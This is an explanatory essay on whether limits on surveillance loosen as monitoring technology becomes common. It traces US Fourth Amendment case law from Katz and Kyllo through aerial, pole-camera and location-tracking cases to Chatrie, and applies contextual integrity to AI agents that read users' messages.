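# Do limits on AI monitoring loosen as surveillance technology becomes routine?

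## What it means for a monitoring norm to erode

A monitoring norm is a shared or legal standard for who may observe whom, by what means and for what purpose. Some norms are law, such as the American rule that police normally need a warrant before they search a house. Others are custom, and most people do not read a stranger's phone on the train even though no statute forbids it. Lawyers and privacy scholars have long suspected that such norms weaken once a surveillance technique becomes cheap and common. The same suspicion now extends to norms for AI systems that read their users' screens and messages or watch the world through cameras.

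The heat camera is a useful first case because its price and legal standing are both on record. On January 16, 1992, William Elliott, an agent of the US Department of the Interior, helped scan a triplex in Florence, Oregon, from a car across the street. The thermal imager detected infrared radiation and showed warm surfaces as white and cool ones as black. The roof over Danny Kyllo's garage and one side wall looked hotter than the rest of his home. Elliott concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana under lamps, a magistrate issued a warrant based partly on the scan, and agents found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the scan was a search that presumptively required a warrant, at least while such devices were not "in general public use".

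In the year of that ruling, a thermal imager cost between $10,000 and $20,000, more than most police departments could afford, according to the police technology newsletter TechBeat's *Thermal Imaging Turns Up the Heat* (2001). By 2010, full cameras started at around $2,000. In 2014, FLIR released a $350 iPhone attachment, according to Optics.org's *FLIR launches 'ONE' thermal imager for iPhone* (2014). A plug-in camera announced in August 2026 costs $139, according to Android Authority's *These tiny USB-C thermal cameras bring professional heat vision to your phones* (2026). In Montgomery County, Maryland, any library cardholder aged 14 or over can borrow a camera for two weeks, according to Montgomery County Public Libraries' *Thermal Cameras*. These figures somewhat overstate the fall in price, since the cheap models are less capable than the expensive ones. Fairfax County Public Library's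 *Thermal imaging cameras* lists prices from $250 to $25,000, with better accuracy and range at the top.

In *Can the Police Now Use Thermal Imaging Devices Without a Warrant* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2010), the law professor Orin Kerr asked whether the spread of thermal cameras should change what the police may do with them. Kerr had used a $120 infrared thermometer outside his own house in winter to trace the rough outlines of his radiators through the wall. If any neighbor can do that, a homeowner who is astonished that the police can too looks a little naive. But the homeowner has the same interest in keeping the inside of the house private as in 1992, and it is not obvious why a neighbor's purchase should reduce it.

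### Erosion, ratchets and anchors

Here, a norm erodes when it loosens because the practice it limited has become common, without a good reason for the change. For example, the norm against scanning houses would erode if police gained the power to scan them freely only because hardware stores now sell the cameras. It would not be erosion if police gained that power because scanning turned out to save many lives with little harm.

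A monitoring norm can erode by loosening once and then no further, or by loosening and later tightening again. Erosion can also be a ratchet, a process in which each loosening makes the next easier and reversal is rare.

An anchor is anything that ties a norm to a reference point other than current practice. The majority in *Kyllo* used one when it said that its rule would preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in the late eighteenth century, a date that stays fixed even as cameras get cheaper. A statute that bans a named practice can serve a similar purpose as long as legislators don't change it.

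### Three senses of "expectation"

Much of the argument about privacy depends on what people "expect", a word with at least three senses. A predictive expectation is a belief about what will happen. A normative expectation is a belief about what ought to happen. A legal expectation is what a person can count on because the law restrains the observer. A homeowner in 2026 might predict that somebody's phone will eventually detect heat from the garage, still think the police ought not to monitor it, and have a legal right to insist on a warrant.

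The three can change separately. A burglar in an empty holiday home may correctly predict that nobody will come by, but he still has no claim to be left alone. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Kyllo*, quoted an earlier decision on this point: a privacy interest that society accepts as reasonable is "critically different from the mere expectation" that the authorities will not find something out. The converse matters more for erosion, because people can come to predict that someone will watch them without agreeing that anyone should. A survey that records only their predictions therefore cannot show that their standards have fallen.

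### The American legal test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In this technical sense, a search is an intrusion that the Amendment covers and for which police normally need a warrant. If a court finds that an observation was not a search, the Amendment places no limit on it, however little reason the police had for looking.

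Well into the twentieth century, courts tied the idea of a search to physical trespass. That changed with the case excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Katz v. United States (1967)*. Federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth, without penetrating it, and recorded Charles Katz passing on gambling information. The Supreme Court held that this was still a search, because Katz had justifiably relied on the booth's privacy when he shut the door and paid for the call.

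Justice John Harlan, in a separate opinion, restated the rule as a two-part test that later courts adopted. The person must have shown an actual, subjective expectation of privacy, and the expectation must be "one that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". When both hold, the person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a government intrusion on it is a search. The subjective part seldom decides a case. Kerr gives several reasons in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Do Subjective Expectations of Privacy Matter in Fourth Amendment Law*, among them that the government can rarely prove what a defendant was thinking. The outcome therefore usually depends on the word "reasonable", which a judge can read as a prediction (would a sensible person have foreseen the intrusion?) or as a standard (should a free society put up with it?).

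Two Supreme Court rulings from the 1970s added the third-party doctrine, which holds that a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information voluntarily given to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery used subpoenas to obtain Mitch Miller's checks, deposit slips and statements from two banks, which did not tell him. The Court found that he had no protected interest in these records because a depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass the information to the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police asked the telephone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialed from home, without a warrant. The Court allowed this too, because the suspect had given the numbers to the company to place his calls.

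The majority in *Smith* relied heavily on routine business practices. It noted that customers see their long-distance calls itemized on their bills, that phone companies regularly record numbers to check billing and detect fraud, and that most phone books mention help in tracing unwelcome calls. From these practices it inferred what callers must expect. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that even if callers know the company keeps records for its own purposes, it does not follow that they expect the government to have them, and that a person who cannot do without a telephone has not really chosen the risk. He also warned that if foreseeable risk settles the matter, officials could shrink the Amendment's protection simply by announcing that they will open random samples of the mail. This problem is known as circularity, because expectations may depend on the very laws and practices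 that courts use them to judge. Marshall quoted Harlan himself, who had written in 1971 that the law's task is to "form and project, as well as mirror and reflect".

The cases seem to have loosened the limits step by step. *Smith* relied on *Miller*, and *Miller* relied on decisions about informants, in which a suspect had confided in an acquaintance who then reported or recorded the conversation. As Marshall pointed out, those suspects had at least chosen their confidants. Someone dialing a number had no comparable choice, yet the Court applied the same phrase, "assumption of risk." But Congress answered *Miller* in 1978 with a statute that gave depositors a protection the Court had not found in the Constitution. The statute generally requires federal agencies to notify bank customers and give them a chance to object, according to *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a page by the Electronic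 Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. In 2018 the Court itself declined to extend the doctrine to records of where a mobile phone has been.

### Contextual integrity

Under the third-party doctrine, protection for information depends on whether a person has shared it with someone else. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity makes finer distinctions. In her theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer (the terms on which it is shared). Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

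| Parameter | Miller uses his account | Treasury agents get the records |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Miller | The bank |
| Recipient | The bank | Treasury agents |
| Subject | Miller | Miller |
| Type of information | Checks and deposit slips | Copies of the same checks and slips |
| Condition of transfer | Ordinary banking business | Subpoena, with no notice to Miller |

When a bank gives a customer's records to the government, the subject and the type of information are the same as when the customer gave the information to the bank, but the sender, the recipient and the terms of transfer are different. The majority in *Miller* treated the customer's disclosure to the bank as settling the question of the government's access. On Nissenbaum's account, the disclosure to the government needs its own justification, which it may well have, since investigating crime is a legitimate purpose and a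 subpoena is a legal process. Marshall's dissent in *Smith* comes close to the same idea: "Privacy is not a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all."

The theory also allows a more exact description of erosion. A norm may loosen in one parameter and hold in the rest, for instance when more recipients are permitted but the type of information stays the same. The theory is still subject to drift, because a setting's norms come partly from what people there habitually do.

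### What an AI agent observes, and for whom

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a person's behalf, often with access to that person's screen, files, messages or sensors. It needs this access to do its work. For example, an agent cannot book a trip around a calendar that it cannot read. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where thirty specialists discussed the consequences of this access. They observe that users become more exposed as they grant agents more permissions to make them more autonomous, and that people disclose sensitive information to AI applications in exchange for convenience. They also note that a single workflow may combine a base model, retrieval software, outside tools and downstream services, each maintained by a different party.

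Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to find an evening for dinner with friends, and the agent reads a message thread in which one friend mentions chemotherapy appointments. The woman is the user, the person the system serves. The friend is a bystander, someone the system observes but does not serve, and has not agreed to any of this. The provider is the company that runs the agent, and its servers may process the thread and keep a log of it. The government could become a fourth party if an investigator later asks the provider for that log. In Nissenbaum's terms, the friend sent medical information to the woman in confidence, and the agent has added at least one recipient.

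American constitutional law restrains only the last of these parties, the government. The *Katz* test concerns privacy "invaded by government action", in the words of the Supreme Court in *Smith*, so a provider that reads the thread for its own purposes has not conducted a search, and neither has the user. Only statutes, contracts, technical design or custom can restrain them. It is also unsettled whether the Constitution protects the friend's message from the government. Because a third party now holds the message, the government could argue from *Smith* that it is unprotected, but the Court in that case stressed that the police had obtained only the phone numbers and none of the conversation. European law reaches further into private conduct. As Jenkins and colleagues explain, the General Data Protection Regulation requires those who control personal data, including companies as well as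 public bodies, to be able to demonstrate that they handle it lawfully, fairly and transparently.

### What would count as evidence of erosion

Showing that a monitoring norm has eroded requires evidence that its limits have loosened, that the spread of monitoring caused the loosening, and that no new reason justifies it.

The first finding requires a baseline, which is easy to get wrong. In *Miller*, the Supreme Court cited a 1925 decision and called it "firmly settled" that a tax summons to a bank does not violate the depositor's rights, so the Court did not see itself as removing a protection Americans had for their bank records. Heat cameras have clearly become cheaper and more common, but that does not show that the limit on their use has loosened. Kerr, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2010, thought there was "a decent case" that police could by then use the devices without a warrant,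 but said he was not sure.

Causation is harder to show, since a limit may loosen after a crime wave or a change of government while the technology happens to be spreading. The best direct evidence is a decision-maker who cites the technology's commonness as the reason for the decision, as the majority in *Smith* did when it described the phone company's routine practices. Sometimes the law itself makes a practice common. According to the opinion in *Miller*, the number of banks keeping permanent records of their customers' accounts was falling in the years before Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required all banks to keep them.

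Whether a new reason justifies the change is partly a moral question, so people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the answer. In some cases the answer is easy. TechBeat describes a police patrol in Plano, Texas, that was scanning a city-run site for vagrants when it found a hot spot at least six feet across in the wall of a building. The cause was a fire with no visible smoke, and the early warning saved the building. If the city then allowed routine scans of its own buildings, it would be acting on a new reason. The logs that AI providers keep are a harder case. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a medical agent capable of catastrophic error has to be auditable, and that the audit trail may itself contain intimate details about patients. More monitoring of that kind serves a real purpose, but it also creates records that someone may later want to use for a different purpose.

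The spread of a device can affect whether a looser rule is fair. Stevens suggested in *Kyllo* that the rare homeowner who wanted to hide unusual heat could make sure the home was well insulated. In 1992 that homeowner had no cheap way to check whether the insulation worked, but homeowners can now do so with a thermal camera borrowed from a library.

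## How a legal test can follow the technology it is meant to limit

The *Katz* test depends on what society accepts as reasonable, so the limit on a surveillance device depends partly on how people regard the device, which may change once they see it everywhere. In theory, this creates a loop. Private buyers first adopt a device for ordinary purposes, such as filming a front porch. People grow used to it and stop expecting to avoid it. When police use the same device and a defendant objects, a court finds that nobody could reasonably have expected privacy from something so common. Police then use it freely, which makes it more common and lowers expectations of privacy again.

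Judge Joel Flaum called this loop a "precarious circularity" in *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. He used the camera as his example. In 1791 nobody expected the government to photograph them, because cameras did not exist. Early cameras were too unwieldy and expensive for fast-moving investigations. Once cameras were small and cheap, police use of them surprised no one, although the drafters of the Fourth Amendment might have balked at it.

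Courts can also change expectations of privacy without any new device. Slobogin (2002), in *Peeping Techno-Toms and the Fourth Amendment*, pointed out that before *Kyllo*, residents of most jurisdictions "assumed the risk" that police would scan their homes for heat without a warrant, but only because courts had said they did. By this reasoning, any ruling for the police justifies itself, a logical flaw that readers can find in the opinions themselves. The claim that the spread of technology weakens the legal test is partly about people, and it fails if their expectations do not actually fall.

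### The view from the air

Three Supreme Court cases about aircraft show judges treating a technology's common use as a reason to protect privacy less. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police flew a private plane 1,000 feet above a backyard with a ten-foot fence and saw and photographed marijuana plants. The Court held 5–4 that this was not a search. It reasoned that although the fence might show that the owner wanted privacy, any airplane passenger "who glanced down" from the same lawful height could have seen the plants. The majority added that "private and commercial flight in the public airways is routine".

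Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, replied that air travelers get only a "fleeting, anonymous, and nondiscriminating glimpse" of the yards below, whereas these officers had flown over one particular yard to look for evidence. This seems right, since routine flights overhead are weak evidence that anyone inspects the gardens.

On the same day, the Court decided *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*. The Environmental Protection Agency had photographed a 2,000-acre chemical plant from several thousand feet up, using a mapmaking camera that cost more than $22,000. The majority said that "highly sophisticated surveillance equipment not generally available to the public", such as a satellite, might require a warrant, but it considered this camera conventional commercial equipment. It also relied on the facts that the photographs showed little more than the outlines of buildings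 and equipment and that the plant was not next to a private home.

In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), a police officer in a helicopter at 400 feet saw marijuana through gaps in a greenhouse. Four justices thought it enough that a helicopter could lawfully fly at that height. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, disagreed and asked whether members of the public flew at that altitude with "sufficient regularity". She required the defendant to prove that they did not, and Riley had offered no evidence. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that, under the four justices' approach, no one could expect privacy from a view that even one person could conceivably get lawfully.

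A test based on legality depends on aviation rules, so it could loosen when a regulator opens airspace for reasons unrelated to privacy. Under O'Connor's test, which depends on how often aircraft fly over, regular drone flights across backyards at 200 feet would weigh against the homeowner even if every drone were delivering a parcel. The homeowner would presumably also have to show how often the drones flew over.

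The majority in *Ciraolo* gave routine flight as a reason for its decision, so the case is direct evidence that a technology's spread can affect a ruling. It is less clear that a norm loosened. Before aircraft, no rule protected a fenced yard from observation above, since nobody could look from there. Owners lost privacy they had in practice rather than a legal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia later acknowledged this loss in *Kyllo*, writing that human flight had exposed parts of the home and its surroundings "that once were private".

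### *Kyllo* and its qualification

By the time Danny Kyllo's case reached the Supreme Court, every federal appeals court whose ruling on thermal imagers still stood had let police use them without a warrant. The scan of Kyllo's home had taken a few minutes. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against him because he had not tried to conceal the escaping heat and because the device showed only vague hot spots, not intimate details of his life.

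Scalia, writing for the majority, asked what limits there are on technology's power "to shrink the realm of guaranteed privacy". He acknowledged that critics called the *Katz* test circular, but thought courts could avoid that problem when the search concerned the inside of a home. The common law had long recognized a minimum expectation of privacy there, so courts did not have to work out what people currently expected. Under his rule, using a device is a search if it reveals something about the interior that officers could otherwise have learned only by entering. The rule was meant to keep privacy at its founding-era level.

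The government argued that the imager had detected only heat leaving the outside walls. Scalia answered that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has left a building, and that the Court had already rejected that argument in *Katz*. He also refused to limit protection to intimate details, writing that in the home "all details are intimate details". Even a crude imager might reveal when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly sauna and bath, and an officer cannot know beforehand what a scan will show. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid without the scan evidence.

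But the rule applied "at least where (as here)" the technology was "not in general public use". This qualification fits badly with the aim of preserving founding-era privacy. If every household owned a thermal imager, the qualification could remove the protection, while the historical standard would give the same answer, because an officer in 1791 would still have had to enter the house to learn which rooms were warm.

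In his dissent, Stevens called the criterion "somewhat perverse" because "the threat to privacy will grow, rather than recede" as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also doubted that the imager met the criterion even in 2001. Manufacturers had made nearly 1,000 units of that model, 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product. Anyone could rent an imager by phoning one of half a dozen national companies.

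Stevens thought that heat leaving a house was as public as the smell of cooking, and that drawing conclusions from it was not a search. He would have restricted only devices that gave the police the functional equivalent of being inside, and left the rest to legislatures. His test would have protected Kyllo less in 2001, but it does not weaken as the equipment becomes more common.

Scalia replied in one footnote that the dissent's quarrel was with the Court's own precedent, citing the sentence about routine flight in *Ciraolo*. Since thermal imaging was plainly not "routine", the majority declined to reexamine the factor. A 1986 remark about airplanes could therefore cause a rule about the inside of the home to lapse as the technology spreads. But the words "at least" leave a later Court free to drop the condition without overruling *Kyllo*, because the majority did not say what would happen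 once imagers became common.

### What counts as general public use

The majority also did not define the phrase. Slobogin found that it could refer to availability, actual use, or use for a particular purpose. An availability test, which he nicknamed the "Wal-Mart test", depends on whether a substantial part of the public can buy the device. He found that Wal-Mart sold a telescope for $59.87 and a night-vision monocular for $129.87. An actual-use test depends on how often people use such devices. A purpose test depends on how often they use them as the police did, so birdwatching with binoculars would not count as the same use as looking into a neighbor's bedroom, which few birdwatchers do.

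How the law treats thermal cameras will probably depend on whether courts consider how available the cameras are or what they are generally used for. A court that considered availability would have trouble calling a $139 phone attachment rare, but one that considered purpose could still protect the home, since firefighters, electricians and doctors use thermal cameras constantly without scanning strangers' houses for signs of crime. Slobogin preferred to make prevalence irrelevant. As a fallback, he proposed a federal law against civilians using technology to spy on home interiors, so that no device could lawfully come into general use for that purpose.

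Before *Kyllo*, courts often judged magnifying lenses by whether they were available to the public. In *State v. Vogel* (1988), South Dakota's highest court allowed police to photograph the inside of a residence with a zoom lens, partly because nobody had shown that the equipment was sophisticated or unusual. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit described a 600-millimeter lens as "commonly available to the public and used typically for telephoto landscape photography". The typical use it cited undercuts its point about availability, because landscape photography does not accustom people to having a lens pointed at their yard.

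*Tuggle* applied *Kyllo*'s phrase "general public use" to cameras as a whole. Between 2014 and 2016, officers used three cameras on utility poles to record the outside of Travis Tuggle's home in Illinois for about eighteen months without a warrant. They could zoom, pan and tilt the cameras remotely, and they counted more than 100 suspected methamphetamine deliveries. Judge Flaum held that this was not a search. He called the ruling a straightforward application of *Kyllo*, because cameras were in general public use, in the pockets of virtually all Americans and on the doorbells of their homes.

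Whether this surveillance seems routine depends on how specifically it is described. Cameras are common, but mounting three on poles and recording one family's front door for a year and a half is unusual. Flaum also argued that if the aerial photography of the 1980s was not a search, then ground-level video of an unobstructed home certainly was not. The comparison works for what the cameras could see but not for how long they recorded, since the older cases concerned brief observation and photographs taken from passing aircraft.

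Still, the spread of cameras may not have decided the outcome. The court could have reached the same result without mentioning doorbells, because anyone in the street could see Tuggle's unfenced driveway and *Kyllo* concerned the inside of a home. Flaum rejected one common argument for the police, that agents could in theory have sat on the poles for eighteen months, as a fiction on which courts should not rely. But he considered himself bound by Supreme Court precedent, and he warned that body cameras, drones, facial recognition and smart devices would follow the same course unless the law changed.

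The Supreme Court declined to hear *Tuggle*. Khabbaz (2022), in *Unmanned Stakeouts*, criticized the refusal as a missed opportunity to update an outmoded doctrine. In November 2024, a Seventh Circuit panel reaffirmed *Tuggle* after another defendant asked it to reconsider, in an opinion written by Brennan (*United States v. Charles House*, 2024). According to FindLaw, the court reasoned that the camera had recorded only what a passerby could see, and that camera surveillance is common and accepted. In a concurring opinion quoted in Techdirt's *Seventh Circuit Again Says Long-Term Pole Camera Surveillance Isn’t Unconstitutional* (2024), a judge argued that changes in both law and technology would support overruling *Tuggle*.

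Flaum listed several other courts that had treated long-term filming by pole camera as a search, including a Colorado appeals court in 2019 and the highest court of Massachusetts in 2020, which relied on its state constitution. South Dakota's highest court, which had accepted the zoom lens in 1988, held in 2017 that two months of filming outside a suspect's home was a search. It protected the suspect even though cameras had become far more common since the earlier ruling.

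### Alaska's different question

Alaska broke most sharply with the federal approach, although the argument from routine flight is unusually strong there. In 2012, state troopers had a tip that John William McKelvey III was growing marijuana at his home in the woods north of Fairbanks. They flew past at about 600 feet, a quarter to half a mile from the house, and took pictures through a lens that magnified roughly nine times. The pictures showed plants in five-gallon buckets inside a translucent greenhouse. The trial judge ruled that this was not a search, noting how much Alaskans fly and that there was an airstrip about a mile away.

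Alaska's highest court disagreed in *State of Alaska v. McKelvey* (2024), where Justice Borghesan applied the state constitution, which expressly protects privacy. Alaska also uses the *Katz* test, but its courts treat what is "reasonable" as a value judgment. They ask whether leaving a police practice unregulated would reduce privacy and freedom to a degree "inconsistent with the aims of a free and open society". The court held that police need a warrant to use vision-enhancing equipment from an aircraft to observe the area immediately around a home, if the owner has shielded that area from view on the ground.

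The state had argued that the troopers used a camera anyone could buy. Borghesan replied that commercial availability was not an appropriate measure, because constitutional protection would then "shrink as technology advances", and he quoted *Tuggle* on circularity. He also pointed out that new technologies often become part of daily life before people understand what they reveal. Few people who signed up for social media foresaw how closely companies would study them.

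Borghesan's opinion is a little unfair to federal law. It describes the imager in *Kyllo* as not commercially available, but according to the record, the public could readily rent one. If availability alone had been enough to allow its use without a warrant, the defendant would have lost.

The Alaska court treated falling costs as a reason to require a warrant. It reasoned that police flights over homes might be rare for now because aviation fuel is expensive and officers are busy, but that drones could make them cheap. A state statute currently limited police drones, but the legislature could change it. Under the federal approach, by contrast, cheaper drones would threaten the warrant requirement by making low flights routine.

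Alaska's intermediate appeals court had considered the same flight in 2020 and thought it "unlikely" that the troopers had violated the federal Constitution, though it did not decide the point. The facts and equipment were the same under the state and federal constitutions, so the difference lay in the legal test used for each.

But the Alaska test still depends to some extent on current practice. Borghesan answered the argument from air travel partly by noting that passengers use binoculars to look at scenery and wildlife, and that there was no evidence they regularly examine people's yards. If they began to, the state would have a stronger argument, though it might still fail. The holding is also narrow. It does not decide whether police need a warrant to look down from the air with the naked eye, and Alaska's older rulings still let officers use flashlights and binoculars from the ground.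 Because the test requires a value judgment, its results depend on the judges who apply it, and it gives police less advance guidance than a fixed rule would.

### The loop in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference between the rules. Suppose society's expectation of privacy against some device can be scored from 0 to 100. The score starts at 80 and falls by 10% a year as the device spreads, so after *t* years it is 80 × 0.9^*t*. A court protects the expectation only while the score is above 50.

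| Year | Score | Rule tied to the current score | Rule tied to the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Protected | Protected |
| 1 | 72 | Protected | Protected |
| 2 | 65 | Protected | Protected |
| 3 | 58 | Protected | Protected |
| 4 | 52 | Protected | Protected |
| 5 | 47 | Not protected | Protected |

Under the rule tied to the current score, protection ends in year five, although nobody has argued that the device has become less intrusive or that police need it more. Under the rule tied to the starting score, protection never ends, because the comparison is between 80 and 50 every year. Scalia's founding-era standard resembles the second rule, but the "general public use" qualification can make it work more like the first.

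So far, the score in the model falls by the same percentage each year. A feedback loop forms when the loss of protection speeds up that fall. Suppose police begin using the device freely after year five, and the annual fall rises from 10% to 20% as a result. The score in year six is then about 38 instead of 43, and a court that wanted to restore protection would have a larger decline to reverse.

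How long protection lasts depends on how much the score falls each year. If it falls by 5% a year, protection lasts until year ten. If it drops to 60 and stays there because people get used to the device without accepting police use of it, protection never ends under either rule. Surveys can test whether stated expectations fall, but judges seldom consult them and usually rely on their own sense of what the public knows.

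### Why public knowledge is a poor test

A court's sense of what the public knows can be badly wrong. *Knowledge and Fourth Amendment Privacy* (Tokson, 2016) examines cases in which courts had to decide whether people know that phone companies record their location. The Third Circuit thought customers were unlikely to know this. The Fifth Circuit said that users know they convey their location when they make a call, relying partly on the companies' terms of service and privacy policies. Both courts made factual claims about what the public knows without surveying the public.

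In an online survey, Tokson asked 810 American adults who used cell phones whether their provider regularly collected information on their physical location. Only 26.5% said yes, while 15% said no and 58.5% did not know. Most of those who said yes then described GPS or Google Maps. Twenty-seven people, or 3.3% of the sample, mentioned anything resembling the cell-tower records at issue in most of the cases. About 90% had not read their provider's privacy policy or even skimmed it in detail. The sample was younger and slightly better educated than the country as a whole, which if anything should have made it better informed about phones.

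Judges are likely to overestimate what others know about a technology, because people tend to assume that others share their knowledge. Judges are wealthier and better educated than most people, and by the time they rule, the parties' briefs have explained the technology to them. Criminal defendants, meanwhile, are on average poorer and less educated than the public, so a court may attribute "common" knowledge to a defendant who never had it. A person may also have heard that phones can be tracked without understanding that a company keeps the records for years. Tokson found courts that treated such vague awareness as a knowing surrender of privacy.

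In the model, a judge may overestimate how far the score has fallen. If the true decline is 5% a year, the score in year five is about 62, but a judge who assumes 10% will estimate 47 and withdraw protection. Flaum wrote in 2021 that Americans "largely accept" that cell phones will track their locations. Tokson's survey suggests that only a few years earlier most phone users did not know whether their providers tracked them, and people cannot accept a practice they do not know about.

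Better surveys would correct such mistakes, but Tokson argues that even a perfect measure of public knowledge would be a bad basis for the law. Protection would shrink as people learned more about technology, and could vanish suddenly after a leak or a prominent news story. He proposes that courts look instead to existing laws and property rights, or weigh a practice's harms directly against its benefits, which is close to what Alaska does. Under a test based on knowledge, a campaign group that exposes a secret tracking program also weakens the constitutional case against it, because the government can use the exposure as evidence that the public knows about the program.

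## Location tracking: how ubiquity became a reason for protection

Smartphones show that courts don't always stop protecting people from a technology once people get used to it. The share of Americans who own a smartphone rose from 56% in 2013 to 91% in 2025, and many of the apps on those phones record where their owners go. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) nonetheless limited police access to those records. It extended constitutional protection to as little as two hours of them, partly because people can no longer do without their phones.

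### From a beeper to a phone

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform to help them follow a car for several hours from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, since anyone on the road could have seen where the car went. The defendant objected that such a ruling would let the police track any citizen. The Court answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology ever made that possible. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, the Court held that using a beeper to learn whether something was inside a private home was a search.

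In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a Jeep driven by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug trafficker in Washington, D.C., and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but for different reasons. Five relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. An overlapping group of five thought that such long tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, pointed out that before computers, following a car for weeks was so difficult and costly that police rarely tried. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was recording their every trip, although their protection came mostly from the expense. He also wrote that people who dislike losing privacy to a new technology may eventually accept the loss as inevitable.

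In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of store robberies and, without a warrant, obtained records that phone companies already held of the cell towers his phone had connected to. One carrier supplied 127 days of records, with an average of 101 locations a day, and investigators had ordered seven days from another. The Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be. A phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices, where a car cannot go. The records also covered everyone, so police could reconstruct the past movements of someone nobody had suspected at the time.

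The government argued that Carpenter had given his location to the phone company and so had no protection under the third-party doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, refused to extend *Miller* and *Smith* to location records, which revealed much more than bank slips or dialed numbers. He also reasoned that Carpenter had not shared the records in any ordinary sense, because phones generate them automatically and are "indispensable to participation in modern society".

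### Two hours near a credit union

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Surveillance footage showed him apparently talking on a cell phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to reveal which phones were inside a given area at a given time. This warrant covered a circle with a 150-meter radius around the credit union.

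Google could answer because of Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, whether or not its owner was using the phone. More than 500 million people had turned the service on. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. They then chose three and received those users' names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

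Police had adopted the technique quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The trial judge in Chatrie's case thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The appeals court then split 7–7 on whether a search had occurred.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that there had been a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied at least as well to Location History. The tower records had placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Location History could place a phone within about 20 meters and estimate which floor of a building it was on. It also took about 720 readings a day, roughly as many as a week of Carpenter's records contained.

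The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that one trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal. She also thought a time limit would do little to restrain police who have a complete archive, because they can pick the two hours that matter, which an officer tailing someone cannot do. And she doubted that courts could administer a limit. If police could freely take six hours of data, for example, courts would have to decide whether they could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

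### Why opting in did not forfeit protection

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. A phone works without Location History, users had to switch it on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan answered first that the choice was less informed than it looked. Google repeatedly asked users to turn the service on, and it warned those with Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell users in the prompt how often it would record their location, how precise the records would be, or that the government might obtain them.

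This answer depends on Google's wording, and it might be weaker for a company with a franker prompt. Alito pointed out in dissent that Google did tell users it could share their location with law enforcement. But few people are likely to have seen this, since most of the phone users in Tokson's survey had not read their provider's privacy policy.

Kagan answered more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry. If opting in forfeited protection, users would lose it for all of these. She compared Location History to a personal journal because users could consult and edit it, and she thought they reasonably regarded it as their own even though Google stored it. The same reasoning could apply to much else that people keep on a company's servers, perhaps including chatbot records.

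Kagan also refused to make protection depend on how many people use a service. At oral argument, the government's lawyer had conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders had enabled Location History. On that view, users could gain protection as a feature became popular and lose it as the feature became less popular. Kagan's reasoning still depends partly on current practice, because she relied on smartphones as a whole being part of daily life. But that is far less likely to change than the popularity of one app.

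### Gorsuch's property route and the dissents

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have abandoned the *Katz* test. He complained that nobody knows whether it concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they should expect, and that judges are badly placed to decide either. He would instead have asked whether the police had searched Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", the words of the Fourth Amendment. Google's agreement called the data "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. In Gorsuch's view, a person who leaves data with Google still owns it, just as someone who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car.

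Pacific Legal Foundation's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* suggests that this opinion may eventually matter more than the majority's. No other justice joined it, but it has the advantage of basing protection on property, which does not shrink when people get used to surveillance. But ownership depends on contracts and statutes, so a company could weaken its users' constitutional rights by rewriting its terms to claim the data, probably without most of them noticing.

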